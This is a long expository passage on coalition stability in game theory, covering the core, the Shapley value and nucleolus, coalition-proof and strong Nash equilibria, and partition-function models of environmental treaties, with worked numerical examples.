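Convexity is sufficient for a core but not necessary. For the three firms, the second to join adds the value of a pair and the third adds the rest of the 100, so the game is convex only if a pair can earn no more than 50. If a pair can earn between 50 and 66.7, the game has a core but is not convex. The three towns also have a core, but their game is not convex because C adds $5 million to A alone and only $3 million to A and B together.

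Markets that pair members of one side with members of the other also have a core. Vazirani illustrates this with a tennis club that enters teams of one woman and one man in a mixed doubles tournament and chooses the teams with the highest total earnings. Whatever each possible team would earn, the club can divide the money so that no group of players gains by starting its own club. Vazirani proves that such a division pays only players who are in every selection of teams that earns the highest total.

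The guarantee disappears if any two members can form a pair. Strass gives the example of a chess club in which each pair that plays earns $1. If the number of players is even and at least four, the core contains only the division that gives everyone 50 cents. If the number is odd, the core is empty because the player left over can undercut someone who has a partner, as the excluded firm did in the three-firm example.

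Suppose that in a voting game, any coalition with enough votes can take a prize of 100 and divide it as it likes, while other coalitions get nothing. A *veto party* is one that every winning coalition needs. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) state in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* that such a game has a core exactly when it has at least one veto party, and that the core then consists of all the ways to divide the prize among the veto parties alone.

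If the other parties can win the 100 without party i, they will stay in an agreement only if they get all of it, which leaves nothing for i. If this is true of every party, then every party must get nothing. But the 100 has to go to someone, so under any division some group gains by leaving.

A committee of three that decides by majority therefore has an empty core. If member 1 gets a veto, the only core division gives member 1 the whole prize. Members 2 and 3 cannot block it because they can win nothing without member 1. Under a unanimity rule, every member has a veto, so every division of the prize is in the core. Any division the members agree on is then stable, though the rule may also make agreement harder to reach.

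### When a fair division is not stable

The Shapley value is the average of the line-up divisions over all possible orders. It is a common standard of fair division because it favours no order of joining. Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that in a convex game it is the centre of gravity of the core's corners and therefore lies in the core.

In other games the Shapley value may not be in the core, as with the three adventurers in the previous section. Quinn's Shapley value of 200 coins is high because the average includes the orders in which Quinn joins Ren alone and adds 400, or joins Azel alone and adds 600. Those orders are irrelevant to whether Ren and Azel would gain by leaving together.

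The gap is larger in the committee with one veto. Member 1 completes a winning coalition in four of the six orders in which the members can join, and each of the others does so in one. The Shapley value is therefore 66.7 for member 1 and 16.7 for each of the others. Members 1 and 2 together get 83.3 but could take 100 without member 3.

Strass gives a more extreme case, in which 100 people have each made a left shoe and 101 have each made a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The only division in the core, and so the only one that no group gains by leaving, gives every maker of a left shoe $10 and every maker of a right shoe nothing. If someone with a right shoe got even a dollar, the other 200 people could leave that person out, sell the same 100 pairs and keep the dollar. Few people would call this division fair. The Shapley value gives the makers of right shoes a share, because in many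 of the orders in which people could join the group, one of them completes a pair.

### What can be done when the core is empty

One response is to penalize leaving. The *ε-core* is the set of divisions that are stable when every coalition that leaves loses an amount ε. The *least core* uses the smallest ε for which such a division exists. In the example where each pair can earn 80, the equal split gives each pair 66.7, so it is stable if a pair loses 13.3 by leaving. No smaller loss would make any division stable, because every division leaves at least one pair 13.3 or more short of 80.

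A uniform loss is simple but may be larger than necessary for most coalitions. Garcia-Segador and colleagues propose reducing coalition values by different amounts, chosen to minimize the sum of the squared reductions. Their algorithm handles up to 20 parties in a few seconds. In simulations with more parties, the adjusted game's core more often contained only one division. For the three firms, this method and the least core both select the equal split.

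Another response is to pay the parties to stay. Bachrach and colleagues define the *cost of stability* as the smallest outside payment that gives the game a core, where the parties receive the payment only if they all stay together. For the firms it is 20, because the smallest total payout that satisfies every pair is 120, or 40 for each firm. For the hospitals it is $1.5 million, but the large machine saves only $1 million over the pair's alternative, so a government that cared only about total spending would do better to let the hospitals split up.

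The subsidy can be larger than the value of the agreement. Suppose seven parties have a prize of 100, and any of seven particular trios can take all of it. Each party belongs to three of these trios, and any two trios share exactly one party. For a trio to stay, its members must receive 100 in total. Adding up the payments to all seven trios counts each party's payment three times, so the parties together need 700 divided by 3, or 233.3. The prize covers only 100 of this, so the outside subsidy must be 133.3, even though two trios could never win at the same time because they share a party.

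Bachrach and colleagues prove that if separate groups never lose by merging, the subsidy needed to keep any group from leaving is at most √n − 1 times the value of the grand coalition, where n is the number of parties. With 100 parties, that is nine times the value. If the parties are also interchangeable, a subsidy equal to the value is always enough. Nearly that much is needed when 101 equal members divide a prize of 100 by majority vote, which requires a subsidy of about 98.

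A small fine may stabilise an agreement that would otherwise need a large subsidy. In one of Strass's examples with ten parties, any coalition, even a single party, can earn 1, and all ten together also earn only 1. Stabilising the agreement with a subsidy costs 9, because each party needs 1 to stay, or 10 in total. The fine needed is 0.9 per departure, and nobody pays it if nobody leaves. Whether either method is feasible depends on whether someone has the power to collect the fine or is willing to pay the subsidy.

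Parties can also choose a division by looking at each coalition's *excess*, which is its value minus what it gets. A coalition with a positive excess gains by leaving. The *nucleolus* is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. *The Core* notes that the nucleolus is always a single division, and that it lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. For the firms with pairs worth 80, the nucleolus is the equal split, but each pair would still gain 13.3 by leaving.

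When a core exists, the nucleolus provides a safety margin. In the water-plant example, C's side payments left it with $3 million and gave A and B no more than they could save without C, so the slightest improvement in their alternative would break the agreement. The nucleolus halves C's share to $1.5 million and gives A and B $5.25 million each. Together, A and B would then lose $1.5 million by leaving, and C would lose the same amount by leaving alone.

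### A model of joint deterrence

Melin's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Core Formation in Asymmetric Deterring Groups* (2022), examines when an alliance has a core. Each member commits to a certain amount of retaliation if an outsider attacks. Larger total commitments make an attack less likely, but if one happens anyway, each member bears the harm from the attack and the burden of its own retaliation. Members differ in how much an attack would harm them and in how burdensome retaliation would be.

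One member's commitment protects all the others without requiring anything from them, so members who decide separately each commit less than they would as part of a group. In the only Nash equilibrium, every member chooses the level that is best for itself, regardless of what the others commit.

Melin calculates coalition values by assuming that when some members leave, the rest stay together and each side does what is best for itself. A member that leaves alone can therefore cut its own commitment while the others' commitments still discourage an attack.

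Melin finds that an alliance of four or more identical members never has a core. Each member must receive at least what it could get alone, or it will leave, but these solo values add up to more than the alliance is worth. Melin confirmed this by computer for four members, and proved that if the solo values exceed the alliance's worth at one size, they also do so at every larger size with the same total capability. Unlike the firms with pairs worth 80, the alliance fails because a member can gain by leaving alone.

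One dominant member can restore the core. Melin considers groups in which one member differs from the rest, and the rest differ only in scale, with costs and capabilities in the same proportion. For these groups, Melin derives a condition that guarantees a core however many small members there are. In one case that meets the condition, the dominant member has eight-ninths of both the alliance's retaliatory capability and its potential losses from an attack. When one member has half of each, the condition narrowly fails, though such a group might still have a core.

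In Melin's calculations, a strong alliance generally needs one member with a large combined share of capability and potential losses to meet the condition. In a weak alliance, the share of potential losses matters more, and a larger share of capability can make the condition slightly harder to meet.

Melin suggests that NATO, with the United States as its dominant member, should therefore deter more consistently than the European Union. Melin draws this conjecture from one model in a master's thesis and does not test it against data. The model relies on particular formulas for the chance of attack and the cost of retaliation, and on every member knowing the others' costs and capabilities. Melin also leaves open whether the dominant member would have to pay the others to stay or could require payment from them.

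## Can a group that breaks away trust its own members?

The strong Nash equilibrium test can reject an agreement because of a joint deviation that the parties would never carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection fails the test because both parties would gain by switching to cooperation together. But each would then do better still by defecting, which would return them to mutual defection. Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that such a deviation should not count against an agreement.

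*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) deals with parties who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. An agreement that passes the Nash test can still fail in this setting, because a group may be able to arrange a deviation that its members would carry out. Bernheim and colleagues therefore proposed *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium*, which holds a breakaway to the same standard as the agreement it would replace, so that a breakaway counts only if its own members would keep to it.

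### Building the definition from one party upwards

The definition for any number of parties relies on the definition for fewer parties, so it has to start with a single party. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) sets out the steps.

With one party, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives that party more.

With two parties, a pair of strategies is coalition-proof if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium gives both parties more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof because it is the only Nash equilibrium.

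Three parties contain six smaller groups, the three single parties and the three pairs. If everyone outside a group keeps their strategies fixed, the group plays a smaller game with one or two players, and the earlier steps already define coalition-proofness for games of that size. A strategy profile is *self-enforcing* if each of the six groups is playing a coalition-proof equilibrium of its own smaller game. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile gives all three parties more. The definition for four parties uses the one for three, and so on.

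*Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) gives a shorter check for three parties. A profile is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium and no two parties can both gain by switching to strategies that are an equilibrium between them when the third party's strategy is held fixed.

Moreno and Wooders instead begin by defining which deviations count. Any deviation by a single party counts. A deviation by a larger coalition counts only if no smaller group inside it has a further deviation that also counts and makes all its members better off. An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a deviation that counts and benefits all its members. They prove that this gives the same result as the original definition if the parties randomise independently.

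A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand fewer joint deviations than a strong Nash equilibrium does, so every strong Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because it must still withstand every solo deviation.

*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses a simpler test by Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz, the *semi-strong Nash equilibrium*. A joint deviation counts against an agreement if all its members gain and none of them could then gain more by changing strategy alone. This is equivalent to the coalition-proof test for pairs, but it is harder for an agreement to pass when larger coalitions can deviate, because it also counts deviations that a pair of the deviators would later abandon.

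### An agreement worth 5 to each of three parties

Suppose A, B and C have an agreement, and each has three strategies: keep the agreement, leave and honour a private deal with another party that leaves, or leave and cheat on that deal.

| What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three keep the agreement | 5 each |
| One leaves alone | 4 for that party, 3 for each of the others |
| Two leave and both honour their deal | 7 each, 3 for the third party |
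| Two leave and one cheats | 9 for the cheat, 2 for its partner, 3 for the third party |
| Two leave and both cheat | 4 each, 3 for the third party |
| All three leave | 2 each |

Keeping the agreement is a Nash equilibrium, because a party that leaves alone gets 4 instead of 5. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because A and B could leave together and get 7 each.

But A and B have no good reason to trust each other. If B honours the private deal, A gets 9 by cheating and 7 by honouring it. If B cheats, A gets 4 by cheating and 2 by honouring it. Since B faces the same choice, both cheat and get 4 each. They would have been better off in the original agreement, so if they foresee this, they will not leave.

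More complicated plans fail for the same reason. Suppose all three agree to draw lots to decide which two will leave and honour a deal. Each would then get 5.67 on average, but the two who leave would both prefer to cheat. A party can get more than 5 only if someone honours a two-party deal, and anyone who honours one would gain 2 by cheating. The original agreement is therefore coalition-proof.

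The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which A and B have left and cheat each other while C keeps the agreement. If A went back alone, its payoff would drop from 4 to 3, so it stays out, and so does B. But if they went back together, each would get 5 and neither would then want to leave again, so this equilibrium is not coalition-proof. The better outcome, in which all three keep the agreement, is coalition-proof even though it is not a strong Nash equilibrium.

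Now suppose A and B each leave a deposit of 3 with a bank, which keeps the deposit of anyone who cheats on their deal. Cheating on an honest partner now gives 6 instead of 9, so both honour the deal and get 7 each, and the agreement among the three fails. Any penalty of more than 2 would have the same effect, because a party would otherwise gain only 2 by cheating. When a breakaway group has an enforcer, strong Nash equilibrium is the better test, because the group can carry out its plan.

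### When the parties deal with each other repeatedly

A and B might honour their deal without a bank if they expected to deal with each other for years. But repeated dealings also give everyone else a way to turn them against each other. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with three people, only two of whom can share a room:

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
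|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella gets | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol gets | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, every arrangement leaves two people who would both rather share with each other. When Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other.

Now suppose they choose again every month. Ann and Bella share, and all three understand that if Bella moves in with Carol, Carol will share with Ann from the next month on. If Bella left, she would get 3 for one month and 1 a month after that, instead of 2 every month. She stays if she values each month at least half as much as the one before. The threat is believable because Carol likes living with Ann best and so would be willing to leave Bella.

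Ali and Liu find that a coalition can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are closely aligned. Otherwise, the parties can arrange to treat one deserter well and another badly, as they do with Carol and Bella. Side payments let members share the gains and losses, but only secret payments fully align their interests. If everyone can see the payments, future treatment can depend on who paid whom, and the coalition still breaks up.

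In their model of a labour market, firms and workers can sustain a wide range of wages if everyone can see past wages. If only the employer and the worker know each wage, only payoffs in the core of the single-period market last. When one party has a veto, the core of a single vote gives that party everything, as in the committee of the previous section. Repeated votes can support a more equal division, but that division becomes unstable if the members can pay one another in secret.

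In most of their analysis, Ali and Liu let a coalition leave whether or not its members can trust one another. They also analyze a version that counts only credible deviations, and find that as the parties become very patient, both versions allow the same payoffs.

### When the deserters can find new partners

Under the coalition-proof test, only members of the breakaway group may deviate again, and they may not bring in anyone else. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, shows what this restriction can miss. In one of his games, three parties choose between two actions each, and these are the outcomes that matter:

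| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Parties 1 and 2 change their actions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Party 3 then changes its action too | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The original agreement is a Nash equilibrium but is not coalition-proof. Parties 1 and 2 both gain by changing their actions, and neither would gain by changing again. But party 3 can respond, and doing so gives it 1 instead of 0. Party 1 then ends up with 1, less than the 2 it started with. If party 1 expects this, it will refuse to join party 2, and the original agreement is safer than the test suggests.

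The water-plant example has the same gap. After A and B left, C could win B back with a better offer. The coalition-proof test does not cover this possibility because C was not part of the breakaway.

According to Xue, the test fits a group that reaches its own agreement, leaves the talks and never approaches anyone outside. This reasonably describes a secret deal that comes to light only when the parties act on it. The test does not fit open negotiations, in which those left behind can make counter-offers. The definition also needs to exclude outsiders for a technical reason, because each step can refer back to a smaller group only if outsiders can't join in.

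Xue describes three earlier attempts to relax the restriction. Greenberg assumed that deviations are public and that any coalition may respond to them. The agreements that survive may not be Nash equilibria, so the parties might need binding contracts to keep them. Chakravorti and Kahn let some of the deserters recruit outsiders who do not know about the earlier deal. The outsiders protect themselves by joining only if any action by the new group that would hurt one of them would also hurt one of the recruiters. Arce argued that political coalitions often grow by adding members, and he assumed that a coalition never breaks once it has formed. This assumption makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but only by removing the problem of trust.

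Xue proposes instead that parties look ahead to the final result of all the moves and counter-moves. Under his definition, the original agreement in the table survives.

### When the parties can coordinate at random

In the original definition, parties that randomise do so independently. Moreno and Wooders argue that parties who can talk before they act can also coordinate their random choices, for example by tossing a coin they can all see. This coordination can make an agreement possible where independent randomising allows none.

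In one game, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If everyone randomises independently, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. They can raise their average to zero by both choosing heads, and neither can then improve on it alone. A pair can gain in a similar way by deviating together from each of the game's other Nash equilibria, so the game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

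Now suppose players 1 and 2 follow the same coin toss, which player 3 cannot see. They always match each other, and they match player 3 half the time, so everyone gets zero on average. Players 1 and 2 cannot do better against player 3, who chooses at random, and player 3 cannot predict the toss. No coalition can gain by deviating.

Coordination can also upset an agreement that would otherwise pass. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. In one coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability one half, and each loses 0.5 on average.

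The firms can improve on this by announcing their intentions first. Suppose each announces "enter" with probability three quarters. If exactly one does, both firms act as they announced; otherwise they randomise as before. The announcements are not binding, but neither firm has a reason to depart from this plan. The average loss falls to about 0.31. The original equilibrium therefore fails once the parties can coordinate.

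The result also depends on when the parties can plan a deviation. Moreno and Wooders assume that a mediator draws a set of actions at random and privately tells each party its own part, and that a coalition must plan before this happens. Einy and Peleg assume that the parties plan afterwards.

In one two-party game, the mediator's lottery gives each party 5 on average, while another lottery would give each 5.25. Both would agree to switch before the draw, but afterwards a party that knows it will get 7, the highest payoff in the game, would refuse.

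### When no agreement is coalition-proof

With two parties, a coalition-proof equilibrium always exists, at least if they can coordinate their random choices. Moreno and Wooders also give a condition that guarantees one for any number of parties. It concerns the outcomes that remain after repeatedly removing every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. If one of these outcomes gives every party at least as much as any other remaining outcome, it is coalition-proof.

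This condition usually fails when parties have to divide a fixed prize, because their interests conflict. Suppose three parties divide a dollar by secret ballot, and any division that gets two votes takes effect. Whatever division they expect, some pair will get less than a dollar between them. That pair can agree to vote for a division that gives both of them more and the third party nothing. Neither gains by going back on it alone, so the deviation is credible. This is true of any agreement they might start from, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. As in the majority committee with an empty core, no agreement holds, even when deserters must be able to trust each other.

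Allowing coordinated lotteries does not always help either. In a three-party game by Einy and Peleg, the payoffs never add up to more than 5, so the party with the least gets no more than 1.67. At any equilibrium, that party can make a deal with one of the others that gives it 2 and its partner 3. Moreno and Wooders show that both gain and that neither would go back on the deal.

Ambrus finds that the lack of a coalition-proof equilibrium in one part of a game can also distort the test's result for the whole game. He constructs a three-party game with a single coalition-proof equilibrium, although all three parties would be better off with any combination of the strategies it does not use. The equilibrium still passes the test because a pair can upset any particular agreement on those other strategies, so the test does not count a move to them as credible. Ambrus concludes that the test is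 reliable only if a coalition-proof equilibrium also exists in every smaller game that the parties could reach by ruling out some strategies.

His alternative is to let groups agree on what they will not do, without settling exactly what they will do. Suppose the three parties dividing the dollar also receive $100 each if all of them vote for divisions that give everyone at least 25 cents. They still disagree about the remaining 25 cents, so no coalition-proof equilibrium exists. But all three would clearly gain by ruling out proposals that give anyone less than 25 cents. This method always leaves at least one possible outcome, though it may leave many.

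### Limiting the size of the coalitions

Another way to weaken the strong Nash test is to consider only small coalitions. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) uses the term *k-resilient* for an equilibrium in which no coalition of at most k players can gain by deviating together. This is Nash equilibrium when k is one, and it is strong Nash equilibrium when k is the total number of players, provided that a deviation counts only if every member of the coalition gains.

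*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) justifies the limit on coalition size by noting that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. It adds that the right limit may depend on the payoffs, since members of a large group have a reason to overcome this difficulty if they can gain enough. The paper also combines this test with protection against unpredictable behaviour, requiring that no coalition of up to k players can gain, no matter what up to t other players do.

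Limiting the size of coalitions greatly reduces the number to check. With 100 parties, there are 5,050 coalitions of one or two members, compared with about 10³⁰ of all sizes. But a size limit does not show whether the members can trust each other. For example, the agreement worth 5 to each party is not 2-resilient, even though no pair would go through with leaving it.

### Making the temptation as small as possible

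For each of these tests, there may be no agreement that passes. Liu and colleagues explain that each party belongs to several coalitions, and an agreement that satisfies one coalition may tempt another to break away. They therefore look for the agreement that comes closest to passing.

They use the score introduced earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the largest average gain per member that any coalition could make by deviating. A *minimum average-strong equilibrium* is an agreement, possibly involving a lottery over joint actions, with the lowest possible score.

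Such an agreement always exists. A small change in a lottery's probabilities makes only a small change in its score, and the set of possible lotteries is closed and bounded, so by Weierstrass's extreme value theorem some lottery in the set has the lowest score. If that score is zero or less, no coalition can raise its total payoff by deviating.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6, 0, 1 and 0.2, the coin toss that decides who defects scored 0.1. To see why no lottery does better, let p be the probability that both cooperate, s the probability that both defect, and d the probability that exactly one defects.

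A party that plans to defect regardless gains 0.4 if both were going to cooperate and 0.2 if it alone was going to cooperate. Averaged over the two parties, the gain from defecting alone is 0.4p + 0.1d. If they switch to cooperation together, their average gain is 0.4s + 0.1d. Since p, s and d add up to 1,

(0.4p + 0.1d) + (0.4s + 0.1d) = 0.4 − 0.2d ≥ 0.2.

The two gains add up to at least 0.2, so they cannot both be below 0.1. For both to equal 0.1, exactly one party must always defect, which makes d equal to 1. The coin must also be fair, because otherwise the party more likely to cooperate could gain more than 0.1 by planning to defect.

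The score includes deviations that would later collapse, such as the switch to mutual cooperation. In the three-party example, keeping the agreement scores 2 because A and B could each go from 5 to 7, even though neither would honour their deal with each other. The score therefore measures how much a group could gain if its members trusted each other, not whether they do.

For a few parties with a few strategies each, a linear programme can find the agreement with the lowest score. Three parties with three strategies each have only 27 combinations of strategies, but 20 such parties have about 3.5 billion. Liu and colleagues prove that no fast method works for every game unless fast methods also exist for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. This is true even if only single parties can deviate and an approximate answer is enough. Finding a lottery from which no party gains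 by deviating alone is easier than finding the one that makes deviating least attractive.

The difficulty depends on how closely the parties' interests are connected. Liu and colleagues draw a link between two parties whenever both can affect the same party's payoff. If the links form something close to a tree, with few loops, their algorithm divides the game into small overlapping parts, solves each one and combines the results. If every party is linked to every other, the work grows exponentially with the number of parties. If a standard conjecture about computation is true, no algorithm can avoid this growth.

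Using the average gain also assumes that coalition members can share their gains. If one member gains 10 and another loses 2, the average is 4, but the second member will not take part unless the first compensates it. Without side payments, it would make more sense to measure a coalition's temptation by the gain of the member who gains least. Liu and colleagues show that this version is hard to solve even approximately, including in games with relatively few combinations of actions.

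## What do the remaining parties do after a group leaves?

A group deciding whether to leave may need to predict how the remaining parties will react. In the water-plant example this did not matter, because A and B would save $9 million whatever C did. But when there are externalities, as with pollution or cartel prices, a coalition's payoff may depend on whether the remaining parties keep cooperating, split up, or retaliate. We then have to assume a reaction before we can define v(S), and whether an agreement passes the core test can depend on which reaction we assume.

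### Five parties that share a benefit

Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, study regions that can each pay to reduce pollution that affects them all. Suppose there are five parties. Each chooses an effort q, which costs it q²/2, and each unit of effort benefits every party by 1. If the efforts total Q, a party that contributes q gets a net benefit of Q − q²/2.

A party acting alone counts only its own benefit. Another unit of effort adds 1 to its payoff and subtracts about q, so it stops at q = 1. If all five do this, Q is 5 and each gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If they agree to do what is best for all five together, each unit is worth 5 to them, so each chooses q = 5. Q rises to 25 and each gets 25 − 12.5 = 12.5.

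The same reasoning works for smaller groups. In a group of size s, each member contributes s, so the group contributes s² in total. What outsiders do changes the group's payoff but not the effort that is best for it. A party's payoff is therefore the sum of the squares of all the group sizes, minus half the square of its own group's size. If the members of each group share the effort equally and keep their promises to one another, these are the payoffs for every way of grouping the five:

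| Sizes of the groups | Payoff to each party |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 9 in the group of four, 16.5 for the party alone |
| 3 and 2 | 8.5 in the group of three, 11 in the pair |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 6.5 in the group of three, 10.5 for each party alone |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 7 in each pair, 8.5 for the party alone |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 5 in the pair, 6.5 for each party alone |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 4.5 |

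This table is a small *partition function*. A partition puts every party in exactly one group, and a partition function gives a coalition a separate value for each partition it can belong to. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, recommend this description for games with externalities because it does not assume any one reaction by outsiders. However, it needs more information. Five parties that all differ can form 31 coalitions, but a partition function needs 151 values, one for each combination of a coalition and a way of grouping everyone else.

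### Which reaction should a leaving group expect?

To use the core, we have to reduce the partition function, or the game behind it, to one value per coalition. Aumann compared the two oldest methods. The *alpha-core* gives a coalition only what it can guarantee its members whatever the outsiders do. The *beta-core* gives it what the outsiders cannot stop it from getting if it can see their actions and respond.

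The alpha-value and beta-value differ in the smuggler and patrol example if neither side can randomise. Suppose getting through is worth 1 to the smuggler. The smuggler can't guarantee getting through, because the patrol might watch whichever road the smuggler takes, so the alpha-value is 0. But the patrol can't stop a smuggler who sees which road it is watching, so the beta-value is 1. In the five-party game, the two values are the same, because the worst outsiders can do is make no effort, and the coalition's best effort does not depend on theirs.

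The *gamma-core* assumes that the remaining parties stop cooperating and each do what is best for themselves. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, defend this version, which they had introduced in the 1990s. A fourth possibility is that the remaining parties stay together and choose what is best for their smaller group. These are the payoffs that each leaver can expect in the five-party game:

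| Parties that leave together | Others make no effort (alpha, beta) | Others act separately (gamma) | Others stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Under the full agreement each party gets 12.5, which is more than every number in the table except 16.5. The agreement is therefore in the alpha-, beta- and gamma-core. But if the others stay together after one party leaves, the core is empty. The party that leaves gets 16.5, so each of the five would need at least that much to stay. That comes to 82.5, and the full agreement gives them only 62.5 in total.

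In any game with transferable payoffs, a coalition's gamma-value is at least its beta-value, because outsiders who pursue their own interests can't hurt it more than outsiders who are trying to hurt it. The beta-value is at least the alpha-value. A division in the core must give every coalition at least its value, so higher values rule out more divisions, and the gamma-core is the smallest of the three cores. It can still be large, and in the five-party game with side payments it includes divisions that give one party as little as 4.5 or as much as 26.5.

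Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, reject the alpha-core because outsiders have no reason to be so hostile. In their example, two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 2 to make, and the price is 14 minus total output. The firms can earn 36 together or 16 each if they compete. One firm could hold the other's profit to zero by producing 12 units, which would push the price down to cost, but it would earn nothing itself. The alpha-core assumes that a firm that leaves could be held to zero profit in this way, so it includes an agreement that gives one firm 35 and the other 1. But a firm offered 1 can break off the talks and expect 16.

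### Small treaties or one large treaty

Economists who study environmental treaties have reached opposite conclusions by making different assumptions about what the remaining countries do after one leaves. Chander and Tulkens write that Scott Barrett, and separately Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, began in the early 1990s to apply a test from models of cartels. A treaty is *internally stable* if no member gains by leaving alone, and *externally stable* if no outsider gains by joining alone. The test assumes that the other members stay together after one leaves.

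In the five-party game, a member of the full agreement raises its payoff from 12.5 to 16.5 by leaving, and a member of a four-party agreement raises its payoff from 9 to 10.5. A member of a three-party agreement gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves. The largest internally stable group therefore has three members. This group is also externally stable, since an outsider's payoff would fall from 10.5 to 9 if it joined.

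Adding more countries does not help. Suppose k of n countries have signed and the rest act alone. A signatory gets k²/2 + n − k. If it leaves and the others stay, it gets (k − 1)² + n − k + 1/2. The difference, which is its gain from leaving, is

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A signatory gains by leaving any treaty with more than three members, however many countries there are. A small stable treaty achieves almost nothing in this model. With 100 countries, a treaty signed by three of them gives each signatory 101.5, compared with 99.5 without a treaty and 5,000 if all 100 cooperate.

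Chander and Tulkens argue instead that a treaty among all countries can be stable. Their treaty sets emissions at the level that is best for the world. It also covers each country's cost of cutting emissions, and every country contributes in proportion to how much it suffers from additional pollution. They show that this treaty is in the gamma-core, so no country or group gains by leaving if everyone else then acts separately.

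The two sides use different tests as well as different assumptions. The internal test checks only departures by single countries, while the gamma-core checks departures by groups of any size. The gamma-core is still easier to satisfy in the five-party game, because the result depends mostly on how the others react to a single departure. If the others stay together, a single country gains by leaving but no larger group does, and if they separate, nobody gains.

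Chander and Tulkens also criticise the internal test for stopping at small groups. If the members of each group look for every gain they can make together, it is unclear why separate groups would not merge. The critics' models usually assume identical countries, so treaties differ only in their number of signatories, and the models leave out which countries pollute and which suffer. Later work has tried to be more realistic. Eyckmans and Finus, for example, divided the world into six regions in a climate and economic model, calculated the outcome for every possible grouping, and tested each one for internal and external stability.

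### Would the others really stop cooperating?

Barrett objected that the threat behind the gamma-core is not credible. In the five-party game, once one party has left, the other four get 9 each if they stay together and 4.5 each if they separate. A party that expects them to stay together out of self-interest can leave and collect 16.5.

Chander and Tulkens reply that the four should look further ahead. If the four threaten to separate and the fifth party believes them, it stays, everyone gets 12.5, and the four never have to carry out the threat. Chander and Tulkens think the four would be irrational to tolerate a departure that leaves them so much worse off.

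Carrying out the threat could also benefit the four if it brought the fifth party back. Suppose the four separate for a year and all five then sign again. Each of the four gets 4.5 instead of 9 in the first year, but 12.5 instead of 9 in every later year, so it makes up its loss by the third year. However, the party that left also has a reason to wait. It gets 4.5 while nobody cooperates, but if the four lose patience and re-form without it, it gets 16.5 every year. The reply shows that the threat can be worth making, but not that the party that leaves will believe it.

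The threat to separate is much less plausible in a large group. Chander and Tulkens accept that the others may reasonably tolerate the departure of a country that plays only a small role. With 100 identical countries, each gets 5,000 under full cooperation. If one leaves, each of the other 99 still gets 4,901.5 if they stay together, a loss of 2%, but only 99.5 if they separate, a loss of 98%. It is hard to believe that they would give up nearly all their gains from cooperating to punish one country, even though it has nearly doubled its payoff by leaving.

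### When one departure leads to another

After one party leaves, some of the remaining parties can leave too while the others stay together. In the five-party agreement, the first party to leave raises its payoff from 12.5 to 16.5 if the other four stay. But one of those four can then raise its own payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving as well, which reduces the first party's payoff to 10.5. Since this is less than the 12.5 it had in the agreement, the first party stays if it foresees the second departure. The deterrent is credible because the second party gains by leaving.

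This also shows that the internal test is inconsistent. The five-party agreement fails the test on the assumption that the other four parties would stay together if one left. But the four-party agreement fails the same test, so it is odd to assume that those four would stay.

In their 2001 model, Ray and Vohra build foresight into a bargaining process. One party proposes a group, which forms if everyone invited accepts. Once formed, a group can't change its membership, and the remaining parties continue bargaining. Each proposer therefore has to work out what the others will do after its group forms.

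The solution starts with the smallest numbers. Two parties get 2 each together and 1.5 each apart, so they cooperate. With three, a party that leaves can count on the other two to cooperate, which gives it 4.5, exactly what it would get in a group of three. Ray and Vohra assume that a party chooses the larger group when it is indifferent, so all three cooperate. The answers for two and three parties can then be used to predict what happens with four, and so on:

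| Number of parties | Best breakaway | Each leaver gets | Each gets under full agreement | Full agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One leaves, three stay together | 9.5 | 8 | No |
| 5 | Two leave, three stay together | 11 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 6 | One leaves, five stay together | 25.5 | 18 | No |
| 7 | Two leave, five stay together | 27 | 24.5 | No |
| 8 | Three leave, five stay together | 29.5 | 32 | Yes |

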